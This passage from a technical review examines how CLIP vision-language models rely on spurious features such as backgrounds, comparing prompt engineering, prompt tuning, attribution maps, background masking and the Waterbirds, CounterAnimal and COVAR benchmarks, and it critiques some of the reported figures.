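| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% → 27.4% | 62.1% → 72.4% |
| Yang, Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 39.6% → 44.4% | 75.9% → 82.6% |
| Yang, Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 45.3% → 47.2% | 72.8% → 78.4% |
| Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 59.4% → 57.4% | 77.7% → 78.5% |

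The effect is inconsistent. The largest gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 19 points, with ResNet-50, but average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 87.8%. The improved worst-group accuracy is only 4 points above the 52% that a better threshold might achieve. With ViT-L/14, group-informed prompts barely changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in any of the three papers. The changes in the Yang, Jiang and colleagues rows are less reliable because their starting figures exactly match those of Chuang and colleagues, and may have been copied from that paper rather than measured in a new run.

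Group-informed prompts helped most on Living-17, where Zhang and Ré report that worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% to 30.0% with ResNet-50 and from 4.0% to 48.0% with ViT-L/14. In this dataset, naming the kind of animal compensates for a poor class name such as "ape" rather than for a misleading background.

Setlur and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompts to ignore the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 77.7% to 86.7% on CelebA. They conclude that this made no substantial difference, but the nine-point gain on CelebA is large. CLIP probably wasn't following the instruction, because it was trained to match images with captions, not to follow commands. The extra words may simply have moved the class vectors in a helpful direction.

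Their unmodified Waterbirds classifier also seems to have done worst on a different group from other ViT-L/14 classifiers. If they used the standard test set, its worst-group accuracy of 59.38% matches 1,339 correct out of the 2,255 pictures in a landbird group, but no whole number out of the 642 in a waterbird group. Yang, Nushi and colleagues' ViT did worst on waterbirds. Prompt wording can therefore change which group has the lowest accuracy, as well as how low that accuracy is.

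#### Inferring the context first

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, split the task in two. CLIP first infers a picture's context, such as its background, and then classifies the object given that context. With $a$ as the context and $c$ as the class, the idea corresponds to

$$p(c\mid u)=\sum_a p(a\mid u)\,p(c\mid u,a).$$

For a gull in front of a forest, CLIP should give most of the weight to "land" and so mainly compare "a waterbird on land" with "a landbird on land". Both texts mention the same background, so mentioning it should favour neither class.

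If text embeddings were exact sums of a class term and a context term, this method and group prompts would both give the same answers as Trager and colleagues' averages over backgrounds. Any advantage over averaging must therefore come from how "land" changes CLIP's text encoding of "waterbird".

An and colleagues report less reliance on spurious features and better accuracy across groups. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how the descriptions are worded. Using several descriptions reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

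### Using the prompt to label groups

CLIP identified the spurious attribute much better than the class in Setlur and colleagues' tests. Asked only about the background, it was right for at least 90.6% of the pictures in every Waterbirds group. For sex in CelebA, the figure was 95.0%. (They describe the CelebA task as predicting sex, with hair colour as the spurious attribute. The accuracies fit the usual task, because 99% for the attribute and 81% for the class are plausible for sex and hair colour but not the other way round.)

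Their theory explains this using a simplified model of CLIP's training. Each picture has a noisy feature for the bird and a clear one for the background, and the two agree in most pictures. Each caption names either the bird or the background. Since "waterbird" and "water" are paired with mostly the same kind of picture, the best two-dimensional encoders give the two captions identical embeddings. Prompts about the bird and the background therefore produce the same classifier, which recognises backgrounds almost perfectly but does worse than chance on birds in the wrong setting.

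Real CLIP is far from this extreme. If the bird and background classifiers were identical, one that recognised at least 90.6% of the backgrounds could classify at most 9.4% of the birds correctly in the mismatched groups. The measured worst-group accuracy was 59.4%. The theory gives a reason class and background texts might overlap, but the overlap is smaller than it predicts.

Setlur and colleagues then used the description of the spurious attribute to group the training pictures. Their method, Prompting for Robustness, uses CLIP to label the background of every picture, combines these labels with the known classes to form groups, and trains a linear layer with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 70.7% for an ordinary linear layer and 93.2% for Group DRO with the true groups. On CelebA, the three figures were 88.1%, 54.8% and 90.8%. The description had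 barely helped as part of a class prompt, but here it was almost as useful as human group labels. The method does also need class labels for the training images.

They also applied it to chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious attribute was the drain that doctors insert to treat one. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, labelled 2,400 X-rays by whether they showed a drain. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.6%, but GPT-4V's labels also defined the groups, so the size of the gain depends on how accurate those labels were.

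### Learned prompts

Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from labelled examples, while both encoders stay frozen. The result is still a linear classifier on the image embeddings, with one vector per class, limited to vectors the text encoder can produce. Learned prompts can therefore fail in the same way as a linear probe, and we can learn little from them about how CLIP responds to ordinary descriptions.

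Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, measured this failure. Ordinary prompt tuning lowered ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 82.9% to 23.9%. To prevent it, they had CLIP guess each picture's spurious attribute and weighted the training pictures by group. Before a rescaling within each class, the weight of a picture in group $g$ is proportional to

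$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta(1-\bar p_g)\big],$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group, $\bar p_g$ is the average probability given to the correct class, and $\eta$ is a setting. At $\eta=0$, every group within a class counts equally. At $\eta=5$, a group with an average probability of 0.6 counts 4.5 times as much as one with 0.9.

Text can also replace the training images. Yang, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenes and water scenes, and joined them into 10,000 captions with equal numbers per group. They then tuned the prompts to classify these captions. Because the captions contain the class names, the prompts could succeed by matching words and then fail on images. The researchers therefore made the task harder by requiring the prompts to identify both the bird and the background.

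Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. The first three rows come from Jiang and colleagues, and the last comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.0 / 77.0 | 62.7 / 73.5 | 43.2 / 84.0 | 82.9 / 85.8 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 49.1 / 84.3 | 32.2 / 95.3 | 58.4 / 90.8 | 23.9 / 94.4 |
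| Weighted by inferred groups | 81.2 / 83.3 | 90.0 / 91.0 | 86.5 / 90.2 | 88.4 / 89.7 |
| Text-only training | 84.0 / 85.3 | 86.4 / 88.3 | 87.8 / 88.8 | 85.3 / 86.5 |

Inferred group labels worked nearly as well as true ones. With ViT-L/14, true labels gave 87.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, both within a point of the results with inferred labels. Weighting evidently tolerates a fair number of wrong labels, since CLIP identified the background correctly for only 72.0% of the pictures in the worst Waterbirds group. But the labels still have to follow the spurious attribute, because groups found by clustering the embeddings gave only 47.8% on Waterbirds.

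With text-only training, naming the background as well as the bird in the prompts raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.5% to 87.8%. Without training, the same kind of prompt scored 47.2%. The paper lists the same 71.5% and an identical average for ResNet-50, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake.

Text-only training still used images with group labels to choose when to stop and which settings to keep. In a stricter test on CelebA with ResNet-50, Yang, Jiang and colleagues based these choices on average accuracy and paired hair colour with an attribute other than sex, such as age or nose size. Worst-group accuracy was between 80.7% and 85.0%, compared with 75.9% for zero-shot CLIP.

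## Where the classifier looks: attribution maps and masked backgrounds

Worst-group accuracy may rise because the classifier relies more on the bird, or only because of a shifted threshold or a clearer class name. To distinguish these causes, some researchers map the image regions that contribute to a prediction. Others remove the background and check whether the prediction changes.

### Comparing an attribution map with the bird's position

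Yang and colleagues made such maps, called attribution maps, for the CLIP models they fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They used Grad-CAM, which starts from grids of numbers inside the image encoder. Grid $A^k$ records how strongly a learned visual pattern appears at each of $n$ positions. If $s_y$ is the score of class $y$, the map is

$$M_y=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial A^k_i}.$$

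The weight $\alpha_k$ is large if strengthening the pattern would raise the class score. The maximum with zero discards evidence against the class.

Let $B$ be 1 inside the bird's bounding box and 0 outside. Yang and colleagues measure the fit between map and box by intersection over union (IoU), in a form that needs no cut-off for the map:

$$\text{IoU}(M,B)=\frac{\sum_i\min(M_i,B_i)}{\sum_i\max(M_i,B_i)}.$$

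The wrong class's map may cover the bird too, so they also compute an adjusted score,

$$\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\ne y}\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B)},$$

where $y$ is the true class. Suppose a picture has four cells and the box covers the first two. If the true class's map is $(0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0)$, its IoU is $1.4/2.4$, or 0.58. If the other class's map is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7)$, its IoU is 0.11, and the adjusted score is 0.84. A high score doesn't require a good fit, however. IoUs of 0.06 and 0.02 would give 0.75, although neither map matches the box.

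### Higher accuracy with lower map scores

For each model, the table lists worst-group accuracy alongside the adjusted score on the group that was worst before fine-tuning, which was landbirds on water for the ResNet and waterbirds on land for the ViT.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 score | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) accuracy | ViT-L/14 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 0.479 | 34.0% | 0.551 |
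| Cross-entropy | 54.4% | 0.139 | 58.1% | 0.680 |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 0.274 | 90.8% | 0.644 |
| Ordinary CLIP loss | 77.1% | 0.128 | 89.7% | 0.697 |
| With spurious language term | 77.5% | 0.499 | 89.7% | 0.711 |
| With spurious image term | 77.5% | 0.587 | 90.5% | 0.709 |

With the ResNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32 points, but the attribution map score fell by almost three quarters. Adding Yang and colleagues' class terms and spurious image term gave nearly the same accuracy and a score more than four times as high. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model needs both high accuracy and good maps to be right for the right reasons.

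The scores for all four groups suggest a different reading of the drop:

| ResNet-50 training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.507 |
| Ordinary CLIP loss | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.510 |
| Group DRO | 0.219 | 0.274 | 0.800 | 0.741 | 0.509 |
| With spurious image term | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.654 |

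After ordinary fine-tuning, the "waterbird" map fits the bird's box far better than the "landbird" map, whichever bird is in the picture. A classifier could produce this pattern by detecting waterbird features and defaulting to "landbird" when they are absent. It would be using the bird in every group, but the "landbird" map can't highlight a missing feature. The low score for landbirds is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the background. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is better evidence that it relies on the bird more than before, since no change of threshold could lift the unmodified ResNet above 59%.

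The averages are more informative. If the two maps fitted the box in the same proportion for every bird, landbirds would score $r$, waterbirds would score $1-r$, and the average would be 0.5. The unmodified, ordinarily fine-tuned and Group DRO models all average close to 0.5. The model trained with the image term scores above 0.5 in every group, so its maps do respond to the kind of bird. But the version with all four extra terms, which had the highest worst-group accuracy, had an adjusted score of only 0.281 on landbirds on water.

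Every kind of training raised both measures for the ViT. Among the trained models, however, the score is a poor guide to accuracy, since cross-entropy scores higher than Group DRO but is 33 points less accurate on the worst group. The ViT's scores also come from images of waterbirds, so a dominant "waterbird" map would raise them.

Attribution maps can still show a difference that accuracy misses. On the baby pacifier images, cross-entropy and the new method were equally accurate in the worst group, but the maps for that group scored 0.454 with cross-entropy and 0.645 with the new method. Yang and colleagues report that only the new method's maps moved away from the baby's face.

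#### Whether the maps are faithful

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM may not match what the model uses. In the last layers of an encoder, the activations at one position contain information from much of the image, so a bright spot over the bird can be partly due to the water around it.

A map method can be tested on models whose bias is known. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, report that their overlap score accurately measures bias on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it revealed correlations that differences in accuracy did not. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tried to use attention (the weights a transformer uses to combine image patches) to predict which datasets would benefit from background removal, but their attention measure didn't distinguish the datasets at all.

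### Classifying the object on its own

Removing the background is a more direct test, because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the classifier alone. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, did this with a method called OCCAM:

1. A segmentation model divides the picture into objects and draws a mask for each. OCCAM drops masks that cover at least six of eight points on the picture's edge, which are probably background.
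2. For each remaining mask, it paints everything outside the object grey, crops the picture around the object and enlarges the result.
3. It selects one object. The label-free rule takes the one for which five CLIP models give the most confident predictions on average. A second rule takes the one that gives the true class the highest probability, so it works only as a diagnostic.
4. CLIP classifies the selected object.

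The table gives results for ViT-L/14. ImageNet-9 contains images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes, and ImageNet-D contains generated images of objects in unexpected places. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. The gap is the difference in accuracy between those two sets of photographs, in percentage points.

| Input | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | CounterAnimal gap |
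|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% | 15.0 |
| Object selected without labels | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% | 8.8 |
| Object selected with the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% | 8.5 |

The last row may be too optimistic, since the rule could select a patch of water that happened to produce the right answer. But in a random sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures, it chose something other than the bird only five times. Using the benchmark's own bird masks instead gave 96.7%, so CLIP can recognise nearly all the birds when it sees nothing else.

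Part of that 13-point gain could come from enlarging the bird. A study could separate the two effects by enlarging the bird and keeping its background. Rubinstein and colleagues provide some indirect evidence with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input and keeps the whole picture. With masks selected by the true label, its worst-group accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.1% without cropping.

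Selecting the object is the weak step in practice. Without labels, masking gained only 3.2 points on Waterbirds and lost 3.3 on ImageNet-9. Choosing the object with the highest class probability lowered the Waterbirds result to 78.6%, below the result for whole images.

#### Species names as prompts

The table's 83.6% for unaltered Waterbirds pictures is well above the 25% to 50% that most studies report for this encoder when they use the words "waterbird" and "landbird". Rubinstein and colleagues wrote one prompt for each species in the original bird dataset, picked the best match and checked whether that species belonged to the water or land group. Their result nearly equals PRISM's 84.2%, although they did not correct for backgrounds. Much of CLIP's failure on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from the class names. Better names can make the background matter less by strengthening the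 evidence about the bird.

The same pattern appears on UrbanCars. The worst group scored 87.2% when the prompts were names of car models, while Mertia and colleagues reported 0.00% for uncorrected class prompts.

#### The gap that remains on CounterAnimal

Masking the backgrounds left more than half of the CounterAnimal gap, even when the true label guided mask selection. This suggests that backgrounds are not the gap's only cause. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the animals in uncommon surroundings are themselves harder to recognise, for example because of how they appear in the photograph. For some CLIP models with other training data, masking hardly changed the gap. Imperfect masks could account for part of the remaining gap.

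### Neutralising the background at test time

*SegDebias* keeps a background in the picture but edits it until it favours no class. The user first names the part that defines the class, such as the bird or the hair. A detector and a segmentation model then find its outline. With that part blanked out, the method adjusts the other pixels until the remaining picture $x'$ is equally similar to all class prompts $t_i$:

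$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{i<j}\big[\cos(f(x'+\delta),t_i)-\cos(f(x'+\delta),t_j)\big]^2.$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $\delta$ is the change to the pixels. The printed formula adds $\delta$ to the embedding, which doesn't match the description of $\delta$ as an edit to the background region. The adjustment stops when the similarities differ by less than 0.001 and takes under 70 milliseconds on average. The method then pastes the bird or hair back and classifies the picture.

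With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points on Waterbirds and fell by 2.5 on CelebA. *SegDebias* blames the fall on blond women making up 49% of the test set, but that is the share of non-blond women. Blond women make up 12%. Smaller encoders gained less on Waterbirds and lost average accuracy:

| Encoder | Worst group | Average |
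|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 25.8% → 36.4% | 79.8% → 74.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 41.5% → 50.2% | 69.1% → 61.1% |

*SegDebias* also compared ways of filling the background around the same bird. Worst-group accuracy was 56.5% with a blank background, 33.9% with one kind of random noise, 64.3% with another, and 71.6% with the full method. None of these fills contains a real scene, so even an "empty" background can evidently bias CLIP towards one class. The full method removes that bias, which has much the same effect as correcting the threshold. This may explain much of its lead over blanking, since a better threshold alone could bring the ViT to about 67%.

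The balance also holds only when the bird is missing. With the bird back in the image, the encoder combines its patches with the background patches, and the result may again favour one class.

Editing the background raised the overlap between the encoder's attention and the target from 70.0% to 79.9% on Waterbirds and from 52.9% to 66.8% on CelebA. *SegDebias* measured this overlap from raw attention weights averaged over all layers, so the map is the same for every class, unlike with Grad-CAM. The increase shows that the edit shifts attention away from the background, but not that the attended features determine the prediction.

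### When masks remove the wrong part

Zawish and Davy used much cruder masks. They sorted each picture's patches into three clusters and kept one as the object. Blanking out the rest raised worst-group accuracy from 50.8% to 66.5% on Waterbirds and from 22.8% to 39.3% on UrbanCars, but lowered it from 79.6% to 65.2% on CelebA. *SegDebias*, by contrast, improved on CelebA with a mask made for hair. When Zawish and Davy also dropped half the patches, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 26.3% on ImageNet-9 and from 86.7% to 52.2% on MetaShift. Missing backgrounds can't be the main reason for this drop, because Rubinstein and colleagues' ImageNet-9 results stayed near or above 90% with better masks.

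To predict when masking helps, Zawish and Davy compare how well the object and the background match a general class prompt. They report that on Waterbirds the background matches "a photo of a bird" better than the bird does. But this result follows largely from their definition of the object. Where they expected a misleading background, they defined the object as the cluster that matches the prompt worse, and they reversed the rule for CelebA. Their test of keeping only the patches most similar to the text avoids this problem, and it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 18.5%. However, the same test hurt results on seven of eight datasets, so patch similarities may be a poor guide to objects in general.

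Masking out an object can also leave traces of it in the picture. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) removed the birds from 1,000 Waterbirds test pictures and ran a trained classifier on the result. Assuming the groups are reported in the usual order, the classifier predicted "waterbird" for 97.3% of the water scenes that had contained a waterbird and 69.7% of those that had contained a landbird. Backgrounds in this test set are unrelated to the type of bird, so the difference must come from the bird's outline or from pixels the mask missed. Accuracy on such pictures therefore overstates how much the background alone reveals.

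Training on many backgrounds avoids blank areas. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* pastes each cut-out object onto many random scenes, averages the embeddings, and trains the encoder to produce that average for the object in any scene. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.3% to 72.1% with CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% with SigLIP 2. Precise outlines mattered little. With a linear layer trained on data where bird and background always matched, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with exact masks, about 90% with enlarged or eroded ones, and 82.5% with plain boxes. The training also makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

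### Backgrounds as legitimate evidence

Ignoring the background is right for Waterbirds because its test set makes the background uninformative, but elsewhere it can be a mistake. Suppose a blurry bird is photographed on water, where waterbirds are six times as common as landbirds, and its appearance alone makes it twice as likely to be a landbird. "Waterbird" is then the better answer, with odds of 3 to 1. If both kinds were equally common on water, that answer would be wrong two times in three.

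*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) gives an example of CLIP failing on a tight crop of an object, and proposes classifying the object and the whole picture separately, then combining the predictions. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, also combine an object-only prediction with one that uses context. The whole picture deserves more weight where objects reliably appear in their usual scenes than where they may not.

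## Tests on natural photographs: which shortcuts CLIP learned

Waterbirds tests one shortcut, which its makers built into the training set. CLIP learned from web captions instead, so it may rely on shortcuts that Waterbirds doesn't test. CLIP can also score low on such a benchmark for reasons other than a shortcut. Several studies have therefore used photographs of real scenes to look for shortcuts.

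### Shortcuts known from ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of real photographs that show a feature associated with an ImageNet class but not the class itself. A classifier that ignores the feature should give the class a much lower probability on these photographs than on photographs that show the class. Every model trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes relied heavily on the spurious features, while models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k relied on them less. Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training set rather than the classifiers, because the features they found using a single model also misled the others. If they are right, CLIP should have learned partly different shortcuts, because its training data is different.

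CLIP shares some shortcuts with ImageNet models. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to background regions that ImageNet models use to recognise loggerhead turtles. Accuracy fell by 74 points for a ResNet-50, 54 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 31 for another ViT-B/32. Noise can also make the turtle harder to recognise, so the drops overstate the role of the background.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked each class's pictures by how strongly they show the class's spurious features, then measured the accuracy gap between the two ends of the ranking for 89 models. These gaps correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models, so a class with a large gap in one model usually has a large gap in others. Adding a linear layer trained on ImageNet to CLIP's frozen image encoder significantly reduced effective robustness, which is accuracy on the difficult pictures minus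 the accuracy expected from the easy ones. This is another sign that a trained layer can add shortcuts that the text prompts avoid.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that researchers overestimate CLIP's robustness because they test it on variants of ImageNet. They built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own shortcuts:

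1. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.
2. They removed poor photographs, including those in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half of the picture.
3. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky.
4. They classified the photographs with a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.
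5. They kept the animals whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group, and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the hard group "counter". CLIP correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

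The accuracy of the model used for the selection dropped by an average of 30.2 points between the two groups, across all the animals. Accuracy for the same encoder type dropped by 22 to 24 points when it was trained on other web data, and by 15.5 points when it was trained on ImageNet labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal captures shortcuts common to CLIP models, and that ImageNet models are more robust to them.

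#### The effect of selecting on CLIP's errors

Wang and colleagues chose a CLIP model for the selection because they wanted a test aimed at CLIP. They also report that the procedure reliably finds the shortcuts of the model under study. But using CLIP for the selection makes the comparison with ImageNet models unfair.

Part of the accuracy difference between the selected backgrounds may be due to chance. Each animal has an average of about 145 photographs per group. If true accuracy were 70% on each of three backgrounds, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 3.8 points, and the best and worst would differ by about 6.4 points on average. That is above the 5-point cut-off, but it can't explain a 30-point drop.

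The selection also favours animals that are unusually hard for this one model. If other models' gaps correlate with its gaps at 0.69, as in *Spuriosity Rankings*, and the average gap before selection is close to zero, a selected gap of 30 points would be only about 21 in another model. Models trained on similar data probably agree more closely, so other CLIP models would show more of the selected gap than ImageNet models would. Selecting animals by an ImageNet model's errors could therefore reverse their ranking.

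The models also differ in overall accuracy, so the table pairs CLIP and ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. The results are from Wang and colleagues.

| CLIP model and training data | Easy / hard | ImageNet model | Easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 / 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 / 56.1 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 76.0 / 53.7 | VGG-13 | 75.3 / 58.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.4 / 64.2 | ViT-B/32 | 79.8 / 64.4 |
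| ViT-B/16, DFN | 85.0 / 70.6 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 / 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 / 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 / 81.5 |

On the hard photographs, CLIP scores almost the same as the ImageNet model in two pairs and 1.6 to 4.7 points lower in the other three. This disadvantage is much smaller than one would expect from the raw drops, and the selection could account for some of it. The ImageNet models have also trained on labelled photographs of these classes, whereas CLIP has only the class names.

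#### Model size and data quality

Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points with ViT-B/16 to 10.6 with ViT-bigG/14, the largest model. More data alone made little difference. With ViT-B/16, the drop was 20.9 points after training on LAION-400M and 20.0 on the much larger LAION-2B. The drop was smaller with strictly filtered data, at 16.1 points for DataComp and 14.4 for DFN.

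A drop measured in points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so a more accurate model can appear more robust than it is. Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for accuracy $p$, partly correct for this. For models trained on LAION-2B, the log-odds drop is 0.88 with ViT-B/16 and 0.75 with ViT-bigG/14, a reduction of 15%, compared with almost half when the drop is measured in points. With ViT-L/14, the log-odds drop is 0.86 for both LAION-2B and DFN, and 0.74 for DataComp. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but by this rough measure larger models and better data mostly raise accuracy in both groups.

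Two chat models that can read images, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, had smaller drops of 8.3 and 10.0 points, but they were also much less accurate, scoring 48% and 40% on the easy photographs. Wang and colleagues gave them 20 possible labels for each animal instead of 1,000. The comparison with CLIP is unreliable because the CLIP results listed for 20 labels are identical to those for 1,000. CLIP should make fewer errors with fewer labels, so the figures were probably copied from the 1,000-label test.

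#### Why CLIP's training can reward the background

Wang and colleagues also offer a theory. Each picture has a feature for the object, with average $y=\pm1$ for the two classes and variance $\sigma^2$, and a feature for the background, with average $\mu a$. The background value $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. Their simplified contrastive loss is lowest when the similarity between an image and a text follows how often their features occur together in the training pairs. A prompt that names only the object then gives a picture the score

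$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{object}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\mu=2$ and $p=0.95$, the weights are 2 and 1.8. Pictures of the positive class have an average score of $2+3.6=5.6$ on the usual background and $2-3.6=-1.6$ on the unusual one, and a negative score gives the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues prove that when a strong enough background feature almost always appears with one class, the classifier misclassifies at least about half of the mismatched pictures.

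They tested the idea by fine-tuning CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, where 80% of the pictures in each class had the same background colour. CLIP's contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour. The theory and the experiment both suggest that contrastive training doesn't protect against shortcuts, but they don't explain why CLIP would be less robust than an ImageNet model.

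### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

A vulture in a tree differs from a vulture in the sky in more than its background, because one is perched and the other is flying. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that most CounterAnimal errors have such causes. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), estimates which regions of a picture CLIP uses:

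1. Sort the encoder's patch embeddings into clusters of similar patches.
2. Block attention to one cluster in every layer, so that the encoder can't use those patches.
3. Measure how far the picture's similarity to the class prompt falls. If the similarity falls from $s$ to $s_k$ without cluster $k$, the cluster's share of the importance is $(s-s_k)/\sum_j(s-s_j)$.
4. Compare the resulting map with outlines of the object and the background from a segmentation model.

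For wrong answers, the map shows what supports the wrong class. If the map overlaps more with the background than with the object, the error counts as background-driven. For the remaining errors, GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Background-driven errors therefore rose from 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy. Confusions between similar classes made up 60.4% of all errors.

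The method probably misses some of the background's influence, though. Suppose a jaguar's body adds 0.21 to the similarity with "jaguar" and 0.20 to the similarity with "cheetah", while the grass around it adds 0.02 and 0.04. CLIP's prediction is "cheetah", with a total of 0.24 against 0.23 for "jaguar". The error counts as object-driven because the animal supplies 83% of the similarity to "cheetah", but the prediction would have been correct without the grass. A small background effect can change the prediction in this way particularly when two animals look similar. A map of the difference between the two classes' scores would detect this effect.

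The masking experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues gives a larger estimate of the background's share, 6.5 of the 15.0 points for CLIP's ViT-L/14. With AlphaCLIP, which still receives the background as input, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. Backgrounds therefore seem to explain between a tenth and just under half of the drop. This shows that CLIP uses backgrounds, but CounterAnimal's raw drop is a poor measure of how much it relies on them.

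#### COVAR

To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens, which gave 33,000 pictures. They made 11 further versions of each picture by changing properties such as the object's size, its position and the viewpoint, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

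OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from the editing itself, and a control that edits each object into its usual setting would measure how much.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models. The table lists ten, including three versions of SigLIP 2. The third column is the background-driven share of errors multiplied by the error rate.

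| Model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures | Share of errors | Share of errors with changed object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 7.3% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 7.5% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 7.4% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 10.4% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
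| DFN ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, 256 pixels | 57.5% | 7.0% | 16.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 7.1% | 20.3% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 42.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 16.3% | 36.0% | 45.7% |

Newer encoders are more accurate, but SigLIP 2 does not appear to depend less on backgrounds by this measure. Its 512-pixel ViT-B/16 is 7.4 points more accurate than the older SigLIP model, but backgrounds cause errors on about 7% of all pictures for both models.

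For most models, changing the object's size roughly doubled the share of errors caused by the background. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but hardly affected this share, so viewpoint changes cause errors that no background correction would fix.

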